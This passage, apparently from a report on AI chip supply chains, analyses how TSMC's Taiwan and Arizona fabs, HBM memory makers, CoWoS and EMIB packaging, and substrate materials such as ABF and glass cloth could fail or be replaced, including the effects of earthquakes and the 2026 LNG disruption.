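| 5 nm and 4 nm | Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell, Google TPUv6, Amazon Trainium2 | Tainan | Phoenix, Arizona |
| 3 nm | Nvidia Rubin, Google TPUv7, AMD MI350 | Tainan | None |
| 2 nm | AMD MI400 series (compute dies) | Hsinchu, Kaohsiung | None |

The 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families brought in 63 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and 2-nanometre only 3 percent, though that share is growing fast. Most current accelerators therefore begin production in a single science park in Tainan. TSMC keeps each new node in Taiwan because, as Wei explained in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a new process needs close contact with the research staff while output is rising.

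### What the Arizona fabs can replace

TSMC's first Phoenix fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields that the City of Phoenix calls comparable to those in Taiwan. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer yields 600 to 1,200 of Apple's chips, depending on their size, that would take 7,000 to 14,000 wafers a month, or about a third to two thirds of the fab's planned 20,000. The rest would go to Nvidia, AMD and others.

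Production of Nvidia's Blackwell wafers was ramping up at TSMC's Phoenix fab by October 2025. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the fab made some of the first dies for the newer GB300 version in July 2026. TSMC still has to fly the dies to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. It began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026.

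Without that return trip, Arizona would be a serious fallback. The four largest accelerator designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic in 2025, and the Phoenix fab could supply about 7 percent. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, Nvidia could outbid Apple for much of that output and keep making Blackwell dies, which the fab already produces. Rubin needs the 3-nanometre process, which Phoenix does not yet have. AI's share of world wafer output has probably also grown since 2025, so 7 percent would cover less of the demand for AI chips.

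The later fabs are some way off:

- The second has stood as a finished building since 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, dates the arrival of its equipment to the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC plans 3-nanometre volume production for the second half of 2027.
- The third should receive equipment in September 2027 and will run 2-nanometre and A16 processes. TSMC promises volume only "by the end of the decade", but the second fab's pace would put it in late 2028.
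- TSMC is preparing the site of the fourth, and broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date.

TSMC's full U.S. plan comes to $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabrication and packaging plants in it. In Japan, TSMC expects to make 3-nanometre chips from 2028, while its German plant will make older types of chip for cars and industry. Over the same years, TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of leading-edge production should therefore fall slowly, and the newest accelerators will probably still be made there first at the end of the decade.

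Taiwanese law also favours keeping leading-edge fabrication in Taiwan. The government lists process technology at 14 nanometres and below as a core national technology, and stealing it for a foreign power carries a prison sentence of five to twelve years. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act strengthened the government's power to refuse foreign investments on security grounds. Officials had long applied a rule of thumb called N-1, which kept overseas fabs one generation behind those at home. In November 2025 a deputy minister, Lin Fa-cheng, described a stricter rule, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations.

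Whether TSMC's Phoenix plant will comply with Taiwan's N-2 rule depends on what counts as a generation. When Phoenix starts 3-nanometre production in late 2027, the most advanced process in Taiwan will be A16. TSMC treats A16 as part of its 2-nanometre family, which would put Phoenix only one generation behind and in breach of the rule. If A16 counts as a separate generation, Phoenix complies. Taiwan's government has reason to read the rule generously, because its January 2026 trade deal with the United States depends partly on TSMC's investment there.

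### Samsung and Intel as replacements

Samsung has the larger outside foundry business of the two, though it earned only about 7 percent of world foundry revenue in late 2025, compared with about 70 percent for TSMC. It introduced a 3-nanometre process in 2022, slightly ahead of TSMC, but low yields kept large customers away. Qualcomm moved its flagship phone processors to TSMC that year, and Google followed with its own in 2025.

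Samsung's 2-nanometre process is doing better. Around the turn of 2026, Korean press estimates put its yield at 50 to 60 percent, mostly on phone-sized chips. If a 1 cm² chip yields 55 percent, the formula above implies about 0.6 defects per square centimetre, and an 8 cm² accelerator die would yield less than 1 percent. Clustered defects and spare cores would raise that yield several times over, but Samsung would still have to remove most of the defects before it could make such a die at a reasonable cost. Designers could also split the chip into smaller dies joined in one package, which would reduce the yield loss but require more design work.

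In July 2025 Samsung won its most important AI order, a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla for the AI6 chip, which Samsung will make at its new fab in Taylor, Texas. Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process in 2023 and has since licensed its technology to Nvidia. These orders give Samsung experience with AI chips and work for a fab outside East Asia, though on a much smaller scale than TSMC's.

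Intel began volume production of its 18A process, roughly a 2-nanometre class, in Arizona in late 2025. That October, its finance chief, David Zinsner, said yields were high enough to supply customers but too low for normal profits, and that he expected them to reach industry standards in 2027. Intel uses most of the output for its own processors. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in 2025, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. The Nvidia deal covers processors that Intel will design to work with Nvidia's GPUs, but does not commit Nvidia to having Intel make the GPUs. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese entrant, aims to start 2-nanometre volume production in 2027.

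The shortage at TSMC is now driving customers to its rivals. On a July 2026 call, Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "very big", and an analyst said several American companies were in talks with Samsung and Intel. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, also found orders moving to other foundries. A designer that qualifies a chip at Samsung or Intel because it cannot get enough wafers from TSMC also gains a second source, so it would not have to spend two years qualifying one in an emergency. But a rival with full order books would have little spare capacity to offer.

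### Earthquakes, water and power cuts

Taiwan lies where two tectonic plates collide, and strong earthquakes are common. Fab machines stop automatically when the ground shakes. Wafers in the middle of a step are often lost, quartz parts in furnaces crack, and engineers must realign the lithography machines before restarting them.

| Event | Effect on TSMC |
|---|---|
| September 1999, magnitude 7.6, central Taiwan | Hsinchu fabs without power for days; most output back within about two weeks |
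| February 2016, magnitude 6.4, near Tainan | Slightly more than 100,000 large wafers delayed by 10 to 50 days |
| April 2021, power cable cut in Tainan | One fab without mains power for about seven hours; press estimates of up to NT$1 billion lost |
| April 2024, magnitude 7.4, Hualien | More than 70 percent of machines back within 10 hours, all within three days; about NT$3 billion lost |
| January 2025, magnitude 6.4, near Tainan | About NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) lost |

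The 2025 loss was the largest recent financial loss, at about 0.6 percent of TSMC's revenue for that quarter. The press estimated that tens of thousands of wafers were scrapped, out of the roughly 17 million that TSMC can process in a year. Losses of this size slightly reduce Nvidia's inventory but do not stop deliveries.

These events are a poor guide to the worst case. The 2024 earthquake struck on the far side of the island's central mountains, and the two near Tainan were moderate. In 1906 an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck near Chiayi, some 50 kilometres from Tainan, and in 1935 another struck between Hsinchu and Taichung. No earthquake of that size has struck so close to a working TSMC fab since the company was founded in 1987. If a repeat of either earthquake wrecked 30 EUV machines, replacing them would use about half of ASML's planned output for 2026, and installing the new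 ones would take more time.

Drought has caused far smaller losses. Fabs need very large amounts of pure water to rinse wafers between steps, and Taiwan depends on typhoons to fill its reservoirs. No typhoon made landfall in 2020, and the following spring brought the worst drought in more than half a century. The government stopped irrigation on tens of thousands of hectares of farmland and cut supplies to large industrial users by up to 15 percent in some areas. TSMC recycled more water and hired tanker trucks, and it reported no significant loss of production. Fabs could replace the lost water at modest cost, and the government gave them priority over farms.

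Electricity is harder to replace. TSMC uses almost 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council, and its share is growing as it installs more EUV machines. Backup generators protect safety systems and some equipment, but they cannot run a whole fab. Even a voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second can spoil wafers. Taiwan shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, which increased its dependence on imported fuel.

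### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy and generates roughly half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar supplied a third of that gas in 2025, enough for about 16 percent of the island's electricity (Simorre 2026, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*). War broke out between the United States, Israel and Iran at the end of February 2026. Tankers could no longer pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of Qatar, and no Qatari gas reached Taiwan in April or May.

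Taiwan responded to the loss of Qatari gas by buying liquefied natural gas (LNG) elsewhere at higher prices. The spot price of LNG in North-East Asia rose from $10–11 per million British thermal units in late February to above $25 in early March, according to S&P Global. American deliveries to Taiwan more than tripled, from 0.44 million tonnes between March and May a year earlier to 1.33 million tonnes. The increase replaced about half of what Qatar had delivered in the first quarter, and other exporters and more coal-fired power covered much of the rest. In May the government reported no electricity shortages since the war began and had secured gas through September, according to Energy Connects' *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). By late July the economy ministry said oil and gas stocks were above their pre-war level.

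Taipower, the state electricity company, expected its fuel bill to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*, 2026). Even if TSMC paid a tenth of the increase, in line with its share of electricity consumption, the cost would be less than 1 percent of one quarter's revenue. The cabinet proposed a record supplementary budget, with most of the money set aside for energy subsidies and investment. Poorer Asian fuel importers had more trouble paying.

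Qatari LNG shipments had still not recovered by autumn. In June, Taiwan's state importer, CPC, hoped to receive Qatari cargoes from early September if the Strait of Hormuz reopened, but in mid-September The Straits Times' *A $9.4 billion fuel bill sees developing Asian nations sour on LNG* (2026) reported that those shipments had almost stopped. In October, The National's *World’s top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter* (2026) reported that the Japanese buyer JERA expected the disruption to last into winter. Taiwan aims to buy 25 percent of its LNG from the United States by 2029, up from about 10 percent in 2025.

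LNG storage remains the weak point, because the fuel must stay extremely cold and tanks are expensive. Taiwan holds enough for 11 days and will raise that to 14 from 2027. It also keeps about 40 days of coal, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*. If gas ran out, the government could cut power to other users and keep the fabs running on the remaining supply, provided the grid stayed stable. The 2026 closure did not force that choice, since replacement cargoes could still dock in Taiwan. A blockade of the island would also stop the American tankers.

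## High-bandwidth memory and its three makers

A TSMC processor die needs HBM beside it to work as an AI accelerator, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make practically all of the world's HBM. A fire at one of their plants would cut accelerator output for months but not stop it. Losing South Korean production would be far worse, because SK Hynix and Samsung build nearly all their stacks there and together held more than 80 percent of the market in mid-2026.

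### Why accelerators need it

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To produce each token, a word or a piece of one, the accelerator reads the weights from memory and multiplies them by the data it is working on. Processors can multiply the weights faster than memory can supply them, so memory speed often determines how fast the model runs. Nvidia's B300 reads 8 terabytes a second from its eight HBM stacks, so it can read 200 gigabytes of weights in 25 milliseconds. A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, reads about 0.6 terabytes a second and would take a third of a second to read the same weights.

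HBM and DDR5 both consist of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). HBM is faster mainly because it has more connections:

bandwidth = number of data connections × speed of each

A DDR5 channel has 64 connections, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation in the B300, has 1,024. At 9.6 gigabits per second each, those connections carry about 1.2 terabytes a second. HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin, has 2,048 connections per stack. Samsung runs each at 11.7 gigabits per second (Park, 2026, *Samsung's HBM Share Jumps from 21 to 33 Percent*), which gives a total of 3 terabytes a second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires, so HBM sits on the interposer.

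### How a stack is built

The memory maker first fabricates DRAM wafers with through-silicon vias, thousands of narrow holes that it etches into the silicon and fills with copper. It glues each wafer to a carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, which exposes the copper ends. It then adds tiny solder bumps, tests the dies and cuts them apart.

The maker then stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve high. Samsung and Micron press each die down with heat, through a film that softens and fills the gap beneath it. SK Hynix lightly tacks the dies in place, melts all the solder joints at once in an oven and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound. This method puts less pressure on the thin dies and carries heat away better. The base die, at the bottom of the stack, passes data between the memory layers and the processor and contains circuits for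 testing and repair. Finally, the maker tests the whole stack at high temperature and full speed. A stack takes roughly half a year from blank wafer to shipment.

Stacking multiplies small losses. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of being sound and properly joined, a twelve-layer stack works 0.99¹² ≈ 89 percent of the time:

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
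| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

One bad joint in a twelve-layer stack can ruin eleven good dies along with the faulty one. At a yield of 99 percent per layer, the maker uses about 13.5 dies for every twelve it ships. Spare vias rescue some stacks, but the maker can't replace a layer if the fault appears only in the final test. SK Hynix's HBM3E yield is around 70 percent, according to people who spoke to Reuters in October 2026. If all the loss came from stacking twelve layers, the yield per layer would be about 97 percent.

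### Three times the wafers for the same memory

Otto (2026), in *Micron*, reports a figure from the company's head of operations, Manish Bhatia: HBM takes more than three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising with each generation. Part of the reason is size. By trade estimates, an HBM die is about 40 percent larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, because the vias and the extra data circuits take up space. Yield accounts for more. If 95 percent of DDR5 dies end up in working products but only 65 percent of HBM dies do, the ratio is

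1.4 × 0.95 / 0.65 ≈ 2.0

Makers also reject dies that run too slowly or too hot for a stack. Until HBM4, they made the base dies on their own memory wafers, which added one die for every eight or twelve memory dies.

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same fabs, so every wafer used for HBM displaces ordinary DRAM, which has been in severe shortage since 2025. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that SK Hynix shifted furthest towards HBM. In 2026, when its HBM4 ran late, SK Hynix moved some capacity back to ordinary DRAM. Phone makers can now bid against Nvidia for memory wafers, even though they don't use HBM.

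### Market shares and plants

SK Hynix's lead has shrunk quickly. The revenue shares in this table come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the sites are the main ones for HBM.

| Maker | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Memory wafers | Stacking and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 57% | 50% | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Icheon and Cheongju |
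| Samsung | 15% | 22% | 33% | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Cheonan, South Korea |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% | Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan | Taichung |

Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (Kwon, 2026, *Samsung Forecast to Pass SK Hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue*). Bernstein used South Korean export statistics, and its growth rates imply that the two firms were almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint Research had SK Hynix 17 points ahead. These estimates differ too much to establish which firm leads. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41 percent of all HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 percent.

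Samsung's recovery divided the market more evenly among companies but increased South Korea's share of it. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell to about 3,900 when calculated by company. It rose to about 7,200 when Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean makers, are counted as one. All of these two companies' HBM sites are within about 150 kilometres of the border with North Korea.

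Micron is American but makes no HBM in volume in the United States. It stacks HBM in Taichung, on the same island as TSMC's main fabs, so an earthquake or blockade could stop both. It is building an assembly and test plant in Singapore that is scheduled to add supply from 2027 (Micron, *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). SK Hynix plans a packaging plant in Indiana for 2028.

### How far the three can replace one another

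An accelerator designer tests each maker's stack with its own processor and package before buying in volume. The tests cover speed, heat, power use and reliability, and a memory maker whose stack fails may have to redesign the die. Samsung announced a twelve-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024, but Nvidia approved it only in September 2025, according to Korean press reports. Reports during 2024 blamed the delay on heat and power consumption, which Samsung denied. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Samsung had to engineer a new design. Samsung's share of HBM sales fell from about 40 percent to 22 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, as Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market* reports.

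For those nineteen months, the world's largest memory company could not fill Nvidia's orders for the product. It was selling the same kind of memory stack to AMD, so its plants could make it, and the quality was good enough for another accelerator.

According to Kwon, the research firm TrendForce reported in June 2026 that problems with HBM4's data signals had delayed customer approval of SK Hynix's memory and pushed its volume production into the third quarter. Samsung had begun commercial shipments of HBM4 in February. Memory makers therefore enter each generation at different times, so Nvidia may have only one or two approved suppliers when the market appears to have three. Stocks of the previous generation, HBM3E, do not help because they do not fit a processor designed for HBM4's wider connection.

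The three makers also buy from many of the same suppliers:

| Step | Important supplier | HBM makers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning and cutting wafers | Disco, Japan | All three |
| Bonding dies | Hanmi Semiconductor, South Korea | SK Hynix and Micron; Samsung relies mainly on its subsidiary Semes |
| Filling gaps with liquid compound | Namics, Japan | SK Hynix |
| Filling gaps with film | Resonac, Japan | Mainly Samsung and Micron |
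| Testing | Advantest, Japan | All three |

If Disco or Hanmi stopped delivering machines, those already installed would keep working, so the first effect would be slower expansion. SK Hynix has also bought bonders from Hanwha Semitech and the Singapore-based ASMPT. A shortage of materials would be more urgent, because production uses them up and they can be stored for only a limited time. SK Hynix designed its process around Namics' compound, and approving a substitute would probably take months. Losing Namics could therefore cut the world's HBM output by up to half, more than a fire at any single memory plant would.

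Memory makers used to produce base dies in their own fabs. HBM4 needs faster logic, and SK Hynix now buys its base dies from TSMC. Samsung makes them on its own 4-nanometre process, as Park reports. Micron's base die for HBM4 is "internally developed and manufactured", according to Micron's *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), but the company plans to use TSMC for the next version, HBM4E. By 2027, two of the three makers will depend on TSMC. This adds little risk for accelerators whose processors TSMC makes, since a halt at TSMC would stop the supply of processors first. It matters more to a designer who moves a processor to Samsung or Intel to reduce dependence on Taiwan and then buys memory with a Taiwanese base die.

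### Losing one site for six months

SK Hynix does not publish its HBM output by site, so any estimate of a loss relies on assumptions. If the company makes half the world's HBM, 60 percent of that output depends on one site, and an accident closes the site for six months, world supply would immediately fall by 30 percent.

The other plants have little spare capacity. Otto reports that Micron had allocated all of its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix have many wafers they could switch to HBM, which accounted for only about 13 percent of their combined DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, if Bernstein's figures are set against the totals in *DRAM Revenue Up 24.5 Percent in Third Quarter* (Park, 2026). But a wafer started on the day of the accident becomes a finished stack about six months later, when the damaged site reopens. Extra etching and bonding lines take months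 to install, and a new fab takes at least two years, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. More money does little to shorten these delays. Epoch AI notes reports that customers had already offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and even its EUV machines.

The surviving lines could work through their unfinished wafers faster and skip planned maintenance. If that raised their output by 10 percent from the fourth month, the sums would be:

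| Effect over six months | Share of normal world output |
|---|---|
| Lost at the closed site | −30% |
| Extra from SK Hynix's other site | +1% |
| Extra from Samsung | +1.7% |
| Extra from Micron | +0.9% |
| Remaining shortfall | about −26% |

Even if the emergency gain doubled, more than a fifth of supply would still be missing. An accident that also ruined the wafers in production would be worse. The site would have to start again from blank wafers after reopening, so the gap would last ten to twelve months. By then, extra wafers from Samsung and Micron would be arriving, provided their stacks had passed the customers' tests.

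Accelerator output need not fall by the full 26 percent. At the start of 2026, Nvidia held raw materials worth about three weeks of sales at cost. If all of that were HBM, it could cover a 26 percent gap for about eleven weeks, though the true figure is lower. Designers could also use shorter stacks. Nvidia has already sold Blackwell chips with eight-layer stacks (the B200) and twelve-layer stacks (the B300). If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, an eight-layer stack uses 36 percent fewer dies than a twelve-layer one, including scrapped dies. Switching about seven in ten stacks from twelve layers to eight would keep accelerator output constant with 26 percent fewer dies. The average chip would have about a quarter less memory, so holding a large model would take more chips. Rubin uses twelve-layer HBM4, and a shorter version would need separate testing.

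A 2013 accident suggests recovery can be quicker than the six months assumed here. In September of that year, a fire stopped SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, which made about half of the company's DRAM. SK Hynix restarted part of the plant within days, switched some Korean production from flash memory to DRAM, and restored full output in roughly four months. Ordinary DRAM production was easier to move than HBM production would be, because buyers could accept a standard part from another line with much less testing.

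A single HBM site is therefore not a single point of failure, because losing it would reduce the supply of accelerators, or the memory on each one, without stopping production. South Korea as a whole is one, because without it only Micron's 18 percent would remain, stocks would last weeks, and rebuilding capacity elsewhere would take years.

### Possible fourth makers

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the closest to becoming a fourth supplier. It had 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 percent a year earlier. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) says the company planned limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year and had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. Only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable, so CXMT would need two to three and a half times as many dies as SK Hynix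 for each good stack. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. US export controls prevent CXMT from buying some advanced chipmaking tools.

Even with better yields, CXMT would be a poor backup supplier for Nvidia or Google, because Chinese accelerator designers would take whatever it made. They are short of memory, and US controls cut them off from most foreign HBM. CXMT could reduce China's dependence on the three established makers, but not anyone else's.

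TSMC's possible entry is more speculative. In November 2026 The Information reported that TSMC was drawing up plans, at Nvidia's request, to make 3D DRAM. HBM stacks finished chips, whereas 3D DRAM would stack memory cells inside a single chip. According to Parekh's summary of the report in *AI* (2026), TSMC could build new fabs or convert an existing plant, and a former head of Micron's Taiwan operations is leading the work. TSMC made memory until 2008. It told Tom's Hardware, in *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*, that it was concentrating on its foundry business. Hsiao (2026), in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, reported that industry figures in Taiwan doubted TSMC would enter DRAM on a large scale soon.

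Volume production of 3D DRAM could take years, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are developing it too. If TSMC succeeded, Nvidia would gain a fourth source of memory and some protection against a crisis in Korea. But if TSMC built the plants in Taiwan, one disaster there could halt production of accelerators' processors, their packaging and a larger share of their memory.

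## Advanced packaging, substrates and glass cloth

TSMC uses its CoWoS process to join most of the world's AI processors to their HBM. In late 2026, Intel started the first batches of a competing package for an outside customer. The materials beneath the chips have fewer suppliers. Every large package sits on a substrate, and one Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90 percent of the glass cloth that keeps substrates flat.

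### Assembling a CoWoS package

Assembly starts with the interposer. In the original version, CoWoS-S, this is a single piece of silicon. For bigger packages TSMC uses CoWoS-L, in which a thin layer of polymer and copper spans the whole package, and small silicon bridges sit only where two dies need very dense connections. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* gives limits of 3.3 reticles for CoWoS-S and 5.5 for CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell uses.

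The work then runs as follows:

1. TSMC builds several interposers side by side on a 12-inch wafer.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks on each interposer. Every die rests on thousands of solder bumps narrower than a hair.
3. An oven melts the bumps to join the parts. Liquid resin fills the gaps beneath the dies, and a moulding compound encases them.
4. TSMC grinds the underside of the wafer to expose its contacts, adds larger bumps and cuts the wafer into modules.
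5. TSMC or a contractor solders each module to a substrate and adds a metal frame or lid that resists bending.
6. Testers run the package at full speed and high temperature.

Nobody can take a finished package apart without damaging the dies, so a fault that spare circuits cannot bypass usually costs the maker everything inside. If Y is the share of packages that pass, P the cost of the dies and memory, and A the cost of assembly, each good package has to carry an extra cost of

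scrap = (1 − Y) / Y × (P + A)

If the parts cost $6,000 (an invented round figure) and assembly costs $950, scrap adds about $140 to the cost of each good package at a 98 percent yield. At 90 percent it adds about $770, about four-fifths of the assembly cost. When HBM is in short supply, the loss is larger because the designer cannot buy replacement stacks and loses the sale of an accelerator.

TSMC's CoWoS yields have passed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Reaching that yield with large packages took time. Nvidia lost early Blackwell output when parts of the package reportedly expanded at different rates and warped.

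### TSMC's capacity

TSMC could process 75,000 to 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month when it began installing equipment at new plants in Chiayi and Tainan, according to TrendForce. Estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) put its monthly capacity in 2026 at 120,000 to 140,000. Other packaging companies add 50,000 to 60,000, which would give TSMC about 70 percent of the total, compared with 90 percent in Akimitsu's table of market concentration. Part of the gap probably comes from what each estimate counts, since contractors often do only some of the steps. TSMC's share of the complete process is likely to be nearer 90 percent.

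Demand still exceeds CoWoS capacity. Nvidia accounts for about 60 percent of CoWoS demand in 2026, and Broadcom and AMD for another 26 percent. Google reportedly cut its 2026 TPU target by 1 million because it could not get enough packaging (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year*). Investors quoted by TrendForce in June expected the gap between supply and demand to shrink from 20 percent to 10 percent by the end of the year. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported a shortage in September, and in October TSMC was reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20 percent.

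Packaging lines are much quicker to build than leading-edge fabs. They need no EUV machines, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives equipment lead times of seven to nine months. If one plant burned down, TSMC could probably replace its output in a year to eighteen months, and its other packaging plants would keep running. Nvidia's finished goods, however, would last only a few weeks. Losing all of TSMC's packaging in Taiwan at once would stop most accelerator deliveries, and TSMC does not plan to open its Arizona packaging plant until 2029.

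### Intel and the other packagers

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the dies' edges, rather than through an interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, also sends power up through the bridges, which HBM4 needs because it draws more current than earlier memory.

EMIB wastes less material than CoWoS. A 5.5-reticle CoWoS interposer is about 69 millimetres on a side, so only about ten fit on a round wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) reports a price of $10,000 per wafer, which works out to about $1,000 per interposer. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* cites a similar estimate by the investment bank Bernstein of $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a Rubin-class chip, against a few hundred dollars for EMIB. TSMC plans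 14-reticle interposers by 2028, and only about three of those would fit on a wafer, so it is developing a version of CoWoS that uses large rectangular panels, with pilot production due in mid-2027.

Low yield could cancel most of EMIB's cost advantage. In May 2026, the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put EMIB-T's yield in development tests at 90 percent (*Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*). With the same $6,000 of parts and $300 for assembly, scrap at that yield would cost $700 per good package. Assembly and scrap would then total about $1,000, compared with roughly $1,090 for CoWoS at 98 percent yield. If Intel also reached 98 percent, its total would fall to about $430. This comparison overstates Intel's cost if many of the faults are in the substrate, because Intel can discard a bad substrate before mounting any dies on it.

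In June no outside AI customer had a product using Intel's EMIB packaging in volume production. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in November Microsoft became the first company to commit to EMIB publicly. At a press briefing on 4 December Intel said it had validated HBM from all three makers for a package 120 millimetres square, and had begun the first batches for an unnamed customer. It did not disclose the yield. *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (GeekRadar, 2026) notes that each finished accelerator must still pass its own tests with its own memory.

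Google is the largest prospective customer for Intel's packaging. It has reportedly ordered packaging for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, and Kuo expects the first of them in the second half of 2027. TSMC will still make the main processor die. Kuo says TSMC is deciding how many of its scarce wafers to give the project, partly because it does not know how many packages Intel can finish and partly because it wants the packaging orders itself. A designer that moves its packaging to Intel still depends on TSMC's fabs and may have less bargaining power with TSMC.

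| Company | Main sites for this work | Position in AI accelerators, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Volume production for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
| Intel | New Mexico, Malaysia | First batches for one outside customer; larger volumes planned for 2027 |
| ASE | Taiwan | Large volumes of substrate mounting and testing; complete packages still at an early stage |
| Amkor | South Korea; Arizona from 2028 | Overflow orders from designers short of CoWoS |
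| Samsung | South Korea | Complete packages for smaller designers, such as the Korean firm Rebellions |

ASE, a Taiwanese company, is the largest contract packager. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts that ASE will expand from mounting and testing into full packaging. This would add capacity but offer little protection against an earthquake or blockade, because most of ASE's relevant plants are also in Taiwan. Amkor, an American company, would offer more protection once its Arizona plant opens. Samsung can make the processor, the memory and the package, but no leading American designer uses it for all three.

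Intel is the only one of these companies likely to replace a large part of CoWoS output outside Taiwan before 2029. But a chip designer could not switch to Intel in an emergency, because bridges and interposers need different wiring. The designer would have to lay out the connections again and repeat the memory tests.

### How a substrate is built

The substrate spreads the package's tiny contacts out to the coarser spacing of a circuit board. Its maker starts with a stiff core of resin-soaked glass cloth with copper foil pressed onto both faces. It drills holes through the core and plates them with copper. It then presses a thin insulating film onto each face, opens tiny holes in it with a laser, plates a pattern of copper wires on top, and repeats the cycle with another film.

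Counterpoint Research describes AI substrates that exceed 100 millimetres on a side and have 20 to more than 40 layers. Losses compound with each added layer, as they do in an HBM stack. If each layer succeeds 99 percent of the time, 82 percent of 20-layer substrates would be good, but only 67 percent of 40-layer ones. An AI chip uses roughly ten times as much insulating film as a PC processor.

The film is ABF, short for Ajinomoto Build-up Film. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the seasoning MSG, developed it from the chemistry of its food by-products. According to heise online's *Chip carrier shortage*, Ajinomoto's market share is reportedly even higher than Nittobo's 90 percent in glass cloth. Substrate makers ran short of ABF in 2021, and at least one, Taiwan's Kinsus, was again spending more to secure it in early 2026. Another Japanese company, Sekisui Chemical, sells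 a competing film in much smaller volumes.

ABF is probably a single point of failure, meaning that substrate makers would run out of it before a lost supply could be restored. They use the film in every layer outside the core, they can store it only for a limited time, and each substrate recipe depends on the film's exact properties. Glass cloth is scarcer at present, so ABF is not the main bottleneck.

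Several companies make advanced substrates, including Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, and AT&S in Austria. Losing one would hurt its customers badly, because chip designers approve each substrate separately, but the others could eventually take over. However, they all buy ABF from Ajinomoto, and nearly all need Nittobo's glass cloth for the largest packages.

### Why large packages warp

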